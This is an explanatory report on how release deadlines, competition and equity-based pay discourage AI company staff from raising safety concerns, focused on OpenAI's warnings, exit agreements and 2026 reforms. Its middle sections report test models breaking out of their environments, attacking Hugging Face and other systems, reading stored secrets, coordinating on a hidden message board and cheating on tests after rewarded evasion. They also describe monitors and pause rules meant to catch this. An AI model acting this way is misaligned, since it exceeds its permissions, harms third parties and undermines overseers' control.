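# Incentive pressure in AI development: how deadlines, competition and job security affect the raising of safety concerns

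## How deadlines, competition and job insecurity can silence a safety concern

Incentive pressure in AI development is the influence that release dates, rival companies and the risk of losing a job have on people who build AI systems when they think something is unsafe. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal to the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, points out that employees are often the first people able to notice a dangerous development or a safety shortcut, and perhaps the only ones. An engineer can see that a test failed or that nobody switched on the monitoring, but outsiders get only the finished model.

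Here, a safety concern is a worker's reasoned belief, which may be wrong, that a system or a decision about it could cause serious harm. Escalation means taking that concern to someone inside or outside the company who has the power to stop or change the work. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it.

### Who can stop a release

Engineers usually don't decide which safeguards an AI model must have. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a published safety framework called the *Preparedness Framework* sets out which tests and safeguards a model needs before training, internal use or release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. Other employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's advice, according to *Evaluating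 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), though OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive parts.

The board committee can halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over OpenAI's duties to its charitable mission, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee twice formally requested a delay and that nobody pushed back. But the committee's members are part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff, which makes it harder for an engineer's concern to reach them.

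Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a *Responsible Scaling Policy* that gives its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But they must explicitly approve it if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other companies' systems impose much of the risk anyway.

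### The routes open to a worker

OpenAI wants people to raise safety concerns first in their ordinary work, with a manager, in a research discussion or at a launch review. Its Raising Concerns Policy, published in January (OpenAI, 2026), adds a route for people who feel uncomfortable doing that or think an issue needs more attention. They can go to the Compliance team, by name or through an anonymous line. Compliance staff then consult experts and may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee. They may also take the concern no further if they conclude that the right people have already made the decision.

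At OpenAI, a worker who reports misconduct such as fraud can expect an acknowledgement within two business days and usually an update within thirty days. OpenAI sets no such time limits for safety concerns, and says that its review of them is not a formal investigation. This is partly reasonable, since a disagreement about risk isn't an accusation. But a worker whose model ships in ten days has no assurance of an answer before then.

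Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously. They can choose who receives the report, and one option is an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Its staff can use the reporting channels in Google's general code of conduct, which also has a no-retaliation clause.

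OpenAI tells its staff that they may take concerns to regulators and other authorities, including the California Attorney General, without informing the company. But there may be no offence to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observed that an action can pose serious risks and violate a company's own policy without breaking any law. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside AI companies escalate concerns first to a senior safety employee, then to an independent oversight body and, in exceptional cases, to government. It concedes that the steps outside the company are hard to establish while such assessments remain voluntary.

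The press is a riskier route. In a summary of its policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Its confidentiality agreements forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. Companies also look for leakers. According to *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders, anonymous insiders disclosed in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had used a custom version of ChatGPT, with access to internal messages and email, to work out who could have seen leaked information.

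The remaining option is to resign, which may free a person to speak, depending on what they have signed, but ends their access to whatever worried them.

People tend to raise concerns inside their organisation before going to outsiders. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 well-known whistleblowers from 15 industries, with cases dating from 1978 to 2020. Half first reported to someone inside the organisation. By the last report, at least 83% had gone to an outsider.

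### Three pressures and three outcomes

Schedule pressure comes from a delivery or release date that has already been set. Competitive pressure comes from the expectation that a rival will gain if the company slows down. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety work can conflict with its immediate competitive and commercial priorities. Job insecurity is a worker's expectation of losing a job, pay, shares, a visa or future work in the field. In practice the three occur together, because a rival's launch often determines the date and people can lose their jobs if they miss it. They are worth separating because each affects a different part of a person's reasoning.

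Silence, overruling and retaliation are also separate outcomes. Silence means that a person has a concern and never raises it. Managers overrule a concern when they hear it and go ahead with the work anyway. Retaliation is punishment for speaking up, ranging from exclusion and poor reviews to dismissal. It can happen even when the company took the advice, and many people whose managers overrule them keep their jobs and their standing.

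*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article republished by Business Standard, reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees say the company added no extra security. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other targets. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company takes every safety report seriously and has channels for them, according to a Chinese summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. If the employees' account is right, better reporting channels would not have helped, because the executives already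 knew about the problem.

Retaliation can be hard to tell from ordinary management. OpenAI's definition covers subtle forms, such as a pattern of isolating someone who raised a concern, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A bad review two months after an employee raises a safety concern might be retaliation or ordinary management.

### A simple decision rule

The way the pressures work is easier to see with a little arithmetic. The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers, and no study has measured these quantities for AI engineers. Suppose a person speaks if

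p × b > s + r × L

Here p is the chance that speaking up changes the decision, b is what that change is worth to the person, s is the time and standing they are certain to lose by speaking up, r is the chance of retaliation, and L is the loss retaliation would bring. For convenience, b, s and L are in dollars. The example starts with p = 0.2, b = $500,000, s = $10,000, r = 0.05 and L = $1 million, then changes one value at a time.

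| Situation | p × b | s + r × L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $100,000 | $60,000 | Speaks |
| A fixed release date halves p to 0.1 | $50,000 | $60,000 | Silent |
| A rival would release anyway, which halves b to $250,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | Silent |
| Layoffs raise r to 0.15 | $100,000 | $160,000 | Silent |

Any one of the pressures is enough to silence the person, even though nobody in the table has threatened anyone and, in the second and third rows, the person's job is as safe as before. Smaller changes can have the same effect when combined. The person still speaks if the date lowers p only to 0.15, or if r rises only to 0.07. If both happen, the benefit of speaking is $75,000 and the cost is $80,000, so the person keeps quiet.

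The outcomes of earlier warnings also change p and r. Colleagues lower their estimate of p when they see a manager overrule a well-argued warning, and raise their estimate of r when they see a dismissal. An anonymous reporting line lowers r, but it can also lower p, because a warning carries less weight when nobody knows how expert its author is. OpenAI's line lets Compliance ask anonymous reporters questions, which should reverse some of the drop in p.

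Beri and Baker's cases, which all involve people who did report, contain rough counterparts to these terms. Doubt that anyone would act on the report, which amounts to a low p, was present in at least 40% of the cases. Fear of retaliation appeared in at least 43%, and social costs, part of s, in at least 47%. The true shares could be much higher (up to 83% for the first two), because the public record on many of the cases has too little detail to show whether these factors were present.

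The rule leaves out motives such as duty and loyalty. Someone who feels bound to speak may do so even when p is close to zero, and Beri and Baker found signs of a moral motive in at least 87% of their cases. A person loyal to a company's mission may speak up to protect it, or stay quiet for the same reason.

The rule also has no term for whether the concern is correct, and many concerns are not. *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with AIWI's founder Karl Koch, describes a survey of staff at leading AI companies in which about half were not confident they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. In finance, where reporting is routine, the US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers, according to Beri and Baker. An award depends on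 a sanction, so that ratio is not the share of tips that were true, but somebody still had to sort through all of them.

A good process must be able to reject a concern. If managers overruled an engineer, that alone is weak evidence that the process failed. It matters more who made the decision, what they knew, and whether they answered the technical point or only cited the deadline.

### Why silence is hard to see, and what evidence there is

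When managers overrule a concern, there is often an email, and a dismissal leaves a file, but an employee who stays silent leaves no such record. Beri and Baker could sample only people whose reports had succeeded, because cases in which nobody spoke rarely become public. They partly compensated by noting what they could find about colleagues who had kept quiet. AIWI's collection has the same gap. Its researchers reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, and in all six with a named whistleblower the company changed something afterwards. Those six cases are a poor guide to an engineer's chances today, because a warning that achieved nothing is much less likely to be included in such a collection.

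From the outside, people who keep quiet about a concern also look the same as people who never had one. Not For Private Gain recounts that, before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI team noticed AI agents on separate tasks exchanging messages on an improvised board but did not understand what this meant. By that account, pressure had not silenced anyone, because nobody yet had a concern to raise.

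Official investigations are the best evidence of what happened in a particular case, because investigators can often demand records and question people who never complained to anyone. But they usually arrive after a disaster, so they miss silence that did no visible harm. Court records are the next best evidence. Witnesses testify under oath and face hostile questions, but only about what the lawsuit needs, and a settlement can end the questioning early. Kolter's testimony, for example, establishes that the committee asked for two delays, but the public still lacks details of when and why it did.

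Documents seen by reporters, such as the OpenAI emails, are weaker evidence than these. They preserve what people wrote before anyone knew the outcome, but a reader has to trust the reporter's selection. Anonymous accounts are weaker still. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, including employees who feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied by pointing to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it may hold back even to its own disadvantage. Two dozen people are harder to dismiss than one, but nobody outside the companies can say how typical they are.

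No single case can show how common silence is or how much a given pressure adds to it. Surveys can reach people who never spoke up, but those people choose whether to answer, and an anonymous survey can't easily verify who they are. To check respondents in its 2026 survey of AI company staff, AIWI planned to look for odd response patterns and ask trivia that only an insider would know. The strongest available evidence on whether a pressure causes silence, stronger even than an official investigation, comes from controlled comparisons. Researchers vary one pressure in an experiment, or find a rule that changed for some firms and not for others, and compare what people do. However, the people in these studies are rarely AI engineers and seldom have a million dollars at stake.

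## OpenAI: staff warnings and release dates, 2022 to 2026

Outsiders know more about OpenAI's deadlines than about any other AI company's. Its staff have complained about the pace since before ChatGPT. In August 2026, after its models had attacked another company, OpenAI published a detailed account of the warning signs it had missed. Most of the other evidence comes from anonymous employees who spoke to reporters, though the company has since confirmed one important point they made.

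### Complaints about security, from 2022

The oldest complaints were about the risk of theft. Five people told Reuters that some staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's security even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, reprinted by AsiaOne, 2026). The staff told top executives and the board that the controls were lax enough for an outsider, such as a foreign government, to get sensitive details of the technology without much trouble. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared store, and anyone with access could see the workings of many projects unrelated to their job.

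Some of these people came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. If they were right, the pressure came from competition rather than a deadline. They had lost the argument, though, and were judging other people's motives. But Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, made the same point about competition under his own name, writing on X that with competition so tense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

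OpenAI disputes part of this, saying that its most sensitive work is kept in separate stores with strict access controls and that the shared store does not hold the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Elana Widmann, a spokesperson, said that few organisations are bigger targets and that the company spends heavily on protecting itself. Both sides could be right, because a thief who can't copy a model can still learn a lot from reading how the company built it.

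### Less time for testing, 2024 and 2025

Pressure from a fixed date is clearer in the case of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. The Washington Post reported in July that the company's leaders had set the date, and that some safety staff felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet it. The tests took about a week, and OpenAI had invited employees to the launch party before testing began. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and it had become public only two months earlier that OpenAI's exit agreements had barred departing employees from criticising the company.

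OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on safety, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the newspaper that a week had been enough time for them, but conceded that the timing was squeezed and that the company was rethinking how it did its testing.

OpenAI described a long testing process for GPT-4o in its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. It reported that more than 100 outside testers, from 29 countries and speaking 45 languages, had access to successive versions of the model for several months before its release. The two accounts probably describe different work, in which case they are compatible. Outsiders can spend months attacking early versions, while the final checks for catastrophic risk have to wait for a nearly finished model.

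When a launch date is fixed, earlier delays reduce the time left for those final checks. Suppose a launch is forty days away, with thirty days planned for training and ten for testing. If training overruns by five days and the date doesn't change, testers lose half their time without anyone deciding to cut testing.

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that staff and outside testers had days to assess OpenAI's newest models, where they had once had months. Testers of GPT-4, which came out in 2023, had six months, and one of them said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some testers of o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance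 between speed and thoroughness. That month OpenAI also revised its safety framework, which now lets it relax some requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

Automation is a fair answer for tests that somebody already knows how to write, since a script can put ten thousand known questions to a model overnight. It is a much worse answer for the kind of discovery that the GPT-4 tester described, where a person spends weeks finding out what to ask. Still, neither newspaper showed that a hurried test had missed something that later hurt anyone. It is also unclear whether anybody asked for a delay in 2024 and was refused. Some of the testers may have felt rushed but carried on without raising a concern.

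### The emails and the attack on Hugging Face

The two employees who emailed top executives about poor monitoring during tests were more specific. Business Standard reports that New York Times reporters saw messages from the exchange. The exchange is better evidence than the stories about GPT-4o because it included a request and a refusal that cited the release date.

According to the employees, OpenAI then added no safeguards, and the company has confirmed something close to this. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's account of the attack, acknowledges that the company had monitors for this purpose and that they did not run on the tests in question.

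It is less clear who refused. According to 杨's summary, employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make most of the day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, is not deeply involved. This does not establish that Brockman or Stuckey wrote the reply.

Independent researchers told the Times that OpenAI had also at first disregarded their reports of flaws that let them read employees' internal messages and users' chat logs. OpenAI says it acts on such reports immediately. Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of a security company, told the newspaper that OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a lab that had grown extremely fast and cared more about beating its competitors than strengthening its own systems.

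In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well they could break into computer systems, and had given them weaker safeguards than its public products have. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and into OpenAI's own network, where they could read 956 stored secrets. No human had told them to do any of this. OpenAI says that the models were mainly trying to cheat by finding the answers to their test questions, and that the attack did not affect its customers' data.

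OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's account and from Sabin's article. An agent here is a copy of a model working on a task by itself.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and others going online without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
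| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the test need not stop |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity knocked out an internal service | The security team repaired it, and testing resumed |
| 11–12 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not yet know |
| 19–21 July | A new alert pointed to unusual activity | Staff began stopping the tests, traced the link to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

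In June and early July, people at OpenAI looked at the evidence and carried on. Nobody outside the company knows why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's technical report contains almost none of its employees' reasoning. The on-call staff may have felt a deadline, thought the activity was harmless, or doubted that they had the authority to stop an expensive test. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were not entirely clear.

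### Whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack

OpenAI thinks that monitoring the models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, would have helped. Its monitoring system reads this reasoning and pages staff when something looks dangerous. The company already used the system on many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding agents, which it considered the riskiest work. It estimates that the version it had in August would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

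There are two reasons to discount that estimate. It describes the August system, and any system OpenAI could have installed in the months after the emails might have been worse. OpenAI had also tuned its monitor for the incident review to detect the kinds of behaviour it already knew had occurred, which would make almost any detector look good.

A bigger problem is that paging staff achieves nothing unless somebody stops the test. The alert of 27 June reached staff two weeks before the break-in, and they let the test continue. Perhaps they would have stopped it if the alert had come from a chain-of-thought monitor. The security tool could show only that something odd was happening in the network, whereas one agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", which is hard to mistake for a technical fault.

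The monitoring would probably have prevented the attack if it had come with a rule to stop the activity first and investigate afterwards. Without such a rule, it might well have failed. OpenAI now expects responders to the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June somebody had to argue for it. A tired engineer with a deadline will find it much easier to accept the default than to argue against it.

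Other missing safeguards may have mattered just as much. OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT models, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Monitoring also does not address the cause of the behaviour. Some models had received rewards during training after getting round their restrictions, and OpenAI thinks this may have taught them to do it again.

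The link between the release schedule and the attack is the least certain part of this account. The executives wanted fast tests so that models could come out on time, but the model mainly responsible for the attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. A deadline for one model could still have left the tests of all of them poorly monitored, which is the most likely connection. But the emails are unpublished, so outsiders can't check which models and tests the two employees had in mind, or whether the executives also gave a technical reason for refusing. There is good evidence that managers overruled a concern and gave the schedule as their reason, but much weaker evidence that granting the request would have changed what happened in July.

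### The pauses of August and September 2026

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that after the attack it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for good results. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety.

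The company said it acted because of the attack and because Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework, at which the company had promised to pause development. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Its announcement does not mention warnings from staff. As far as outsiders can tell, the company acted because of a public disaster and a written rule that left it little choice, some months after two employees had asked by email for part of what it then did.

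OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the same chips run both the tests and the monitoring, ten days of testing become twelve. That excludes the time engineers spend building the system, and OpenAI says the computing power needed varies a lot between tests. Two days is a serious delay for a team with a fixed launch date, but it is small compared with the "great cost and delays to frontier research" that the company says its new security standards caused.

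The pause also put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic, whose own models had also hacked real systems during testing, said its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Neither company stopped altogether, but OpenAI therefore slowed down without any assurance that its closest rival would do the same.

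A second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September an agent in training, which should have had only a stored copy of the web, reached the public internet and used a chatbot there. OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and expected to pause again. OpenAI resumed on 1 October.

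This was a real change in behaviour. In early July OpenAI had repaired a broken service and restarted its tests within days, but in September it stopped nearly everything because an agent had talked to a chatbot. By then, however, lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, and Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena. Stopping is easier under such scrutiny, and nobody yet knows what the company would do with less outside pressure and a launch approaching.

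### Robinson's resignation and the nuclear comparison

OpenAI explained the September pause in terms of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The company said its safety case for the training run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption turned out to be false, so the safety case no longer held and the run had to stop.

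With a safety case, an engineer who worries about a test only has to show that a stated assumption is wrong, instead of persuading a busy executive that something bad will happen. That narrower claim is also harder to dismiss by citing a deadline.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, thought the company was still far from this kind of care. He resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped to draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He had probably seen more than most people of how release dates affect safety work there.

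Robinson criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge. Frequent releases help a company learn, because real users find faults that no tester would think of, but the approach works only as long as each mistake is small enough to fix afterwards. Robinson argued that AI systems can now make mistakes too large for that, and that OpenAI does not take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next".

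He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that a single human mistake cannot lead to disaster. He wrote that the companies don't know how to do this but other people do, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The events of June and July fit his description, because when the on-call staff misjudged one alert, there was little else to keep the models from reaching Hugging Face.

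OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. That week, Constantin reports, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. This is the best evidence on OpenAI's side, because the company changed a planned launch in response to a test result. Robinson could fairly answer that holding back a model that has failed a test is the minimum, and that his complaint was about how much care goes into the work before anyone sees a result.

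The harder disagreement is over whether nuclear methods would work at all. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published five days before Robinson's essay, says that some structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee, making it difficult to build them as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. This is reasonable, since reactor designers know fairly well how uranium will behave, while OpenAI's engineers had not expected the models they were testing to set up a message board. But the argument is awkward for OpenAI, because a company that can't predict how its next model will behave has more reason to go slowly.

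### What OpenAI changed

By then OpenAI had also begun to act on the older complaints about theft. In August Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources for the AsiaOne story. Employees had been asking for better security since 2022. If the company could find that many engineers within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, a shortage of people can't have been the main obstacle before the attack. In November OpenAI announced another round of security testing with an outside firm, Cathedral.

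The main reforms came on 18 November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out safeguards for research, staff use and public release. A model now needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next, and OpenAI has made safety cases part of the process. OpenAI trains frontier models without any connection to the live internet. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system halts the work automatically, and a research job stops producing output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

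In June, staff had two weeks to stop the test and decided not to, so slow machinery was not the problem, although the 35 seconds got the headline. The automatic halt and the 30-minute rule do more to address this, because they take some of the decision away from people who might be thinking about a launch. The reviews could also help if the reviewers can hold a model back after the company has set a release date. A commercially important launch with worrying results that fall short of a clear failure will test whether they can.

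The reforms also rely on employees to keep pointing out what the monitors miss. Many felt able to do so until the autumn of 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni recall that staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. They wrote this in October, a week after OpenAI fired all three of them, and added that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

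## Equity, exit agreements and dismissals at AI companies

An engineer who loses a job at an AI company usually loses more than a salary. According to Business Insider, tech workers often take most of their pay in equity, accepting less cash for shares that could be worth millions if the company does well. Someone who raises safety concerns may be risking those shares as well as their salary.

### How shares make speaking expensive

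Employees earn their shares in instalments, a process called vesting, often after a minimum period in which they earn none. Suppose a company promises an engineer $2 million in shares, vesting evenly over four years. After eighteen months she has earned $750,000. If the company fires her then, she loses the other $1.25 million, and she knows this even if nobody threatens her.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic over safety in 2026 after four months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that staff must stay for six months before their stock vests, so he had nothing to gain from talking up Anthropic's valuation. This makes him more credible than a critic with money in the company, although he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's rival. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried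 about what the pressure to race would do later.

Even vested shares can be hard to sell. A private company's shares don't trade on an exchange, so staff mostly sell them in tender offers, which are sales that the company arranges or approves. The company can decide when these happen and who takes part, so an employee with valuable shares can depend on its cooperation for years to turn them into cash.

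A public listing weakens that hold because staff can eventually sell vested shares on the exchange. Insiders usually cannot sell during an initial lock-up, which often lasts about six months. Staff can see the share price change during this period but cannot act on it, so someone who discovers a safety problem has a strong financial reason to wait before raising it. After the lock-up, the company has much less power over vested shares, but staff can still lose unvested ones.

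Speaking up can also cost employees money even when their managers treat them fairly. If a public warning takes 5% off the company's value, an employee with $2 million in shares loses $100,000, and so does every colleague with the same holding. The employee may find it harder to face those colleagues than the managers. Consistent with this, research on listed companies found fewer whistleblower allegations at misreporting firms that had granted ordinary staff more stock options.

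However, owning shares can also give employees a reason to get dangerous faults fixed, because those who expect to hold their shares for ten years will lose heavily if the company causes a disaster. This is mostly a reason to raise problems quietly inside the company, and it is a weak one for anyone who plans to sell next month.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI also threatened to take away equity that departing staff had already earned, which is much less common than letting unvested shares lapse. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that the practice was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

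Kelsey Piper of Vox obtained the documents, and Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her reports at length. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a general release, a contract giving up legal claims, which also contained non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms. Signatories promised never to criticise OpenAI, and even admitting that the non-disclosure agreement existed would break it.

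In two cases that Vox reviewed, departing employees had seven days before the documents expired to find a lawyer, work through long and complicated papers, and decide whether to risk what could be millions of dollars. Most signed. When one man refused and sought legal advice, the company stopped saying it could cancel his equity and instead said it could stop him from selling it, which is nearly as bad at a private company.

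In the decision rule's starting case, r, the chance of retaliation, was 5%. But if a departing employee believed OpenAI's exit papers, they would treat the loss as certain (r = 1). With $2 million at stake, they would refuse to sign only if they valued the freedom to speak at more than that.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign an exit agreement when he left in 2024, with nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. He later wrote that the equity probably amounted to at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, losing it would have left them with about $350,000 or less. Even after refusing, he was not free to reveal everything, because the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined still applied.

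The secrecy also prevented anyone who had signed from warning a colleague who was thinking of resigning, or from telling a journalist why they had no comment. Piper wrote that the resignations of several prominent OpenAI staff had led to speculation because nobody who had worked there was talking.

Vox published its first story in mid-May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He called the provision allowing it to do so a mistake and said he had not known about it. Vox then published more documents, including incorporation papers dated 10 April 2023 with his signature. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* concluded that the documents suggested he had known.

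The signature shows that Altman approved the papers but does not prove that he had read the clause, since chief executives sign many long documents. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, made a stronger accusation in an April 2025 court declaration, stating that Altman had directly lied to employees about how much he knew. But Markov was by then working for Anthropic (Fortune, 2025), and he made the declaration in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

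Whether Altman knew makes little difference to the effect on staff. His assurance that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity also offers limited reassurance, because the threat could work without being carried out, and most people had signed.

Within a week of the first story, OpenAI reversed its position. It wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. According to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms and to remove them from its standard exit papers. OpenAI apologised for taking so long. The exception was mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the leaver. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees, so some may have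 remained bound.

OpenAI says it set up its anonymous reporting line the month before, in April 2024. For a few weeks, the company was inviting staff to report concerns in confidence while its exit agreements still put at risk the savings of anyone who wanted to voice those concerns after leaving. The line was an improvement for employees who wanted a manager to fix a problem, but it did nothing for those who were resigning because they had already tried that without success.

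### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI companies know far more than outsiders about the dangers of their systems and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They said confidentiality agreements stopped staff from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. They also said ordinary whistleblower law was little help, because it mostly covers illegal acts and many of the risks came from conduct that was still legal.

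One of the signatories, Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, later gave the US Senate the full text. The group asked companies to commit to four things:

1. Make no agreement that bars criticism over risks, enforce none, and never punish critics by interfering with pay they have already earned.
2. Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
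3. Support open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept. An employee could decide alone that the other routes had failed, and nobody can take back a technical secret once it is public. The signatories partly addressed this objection by agreeing that staff should go through an anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed, but the letter does not specify who would judge whether it was adequate.

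Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee to sign openly, Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind. Four people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and they may have had other reasons for staying anonymous. But they signed less than two weeks after OpenAI had apologised and promised not to take away vested equity, so they were evidently still uncomfortable criticising their employer by name after that promise.

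Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the group offered few details of what had alarmed them. The complaint is fair, since readers have to decide whether to believe the group, but it is also partly unfair because the group was asking for permission to give such details. Saunders gave some in September, when he told senators that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

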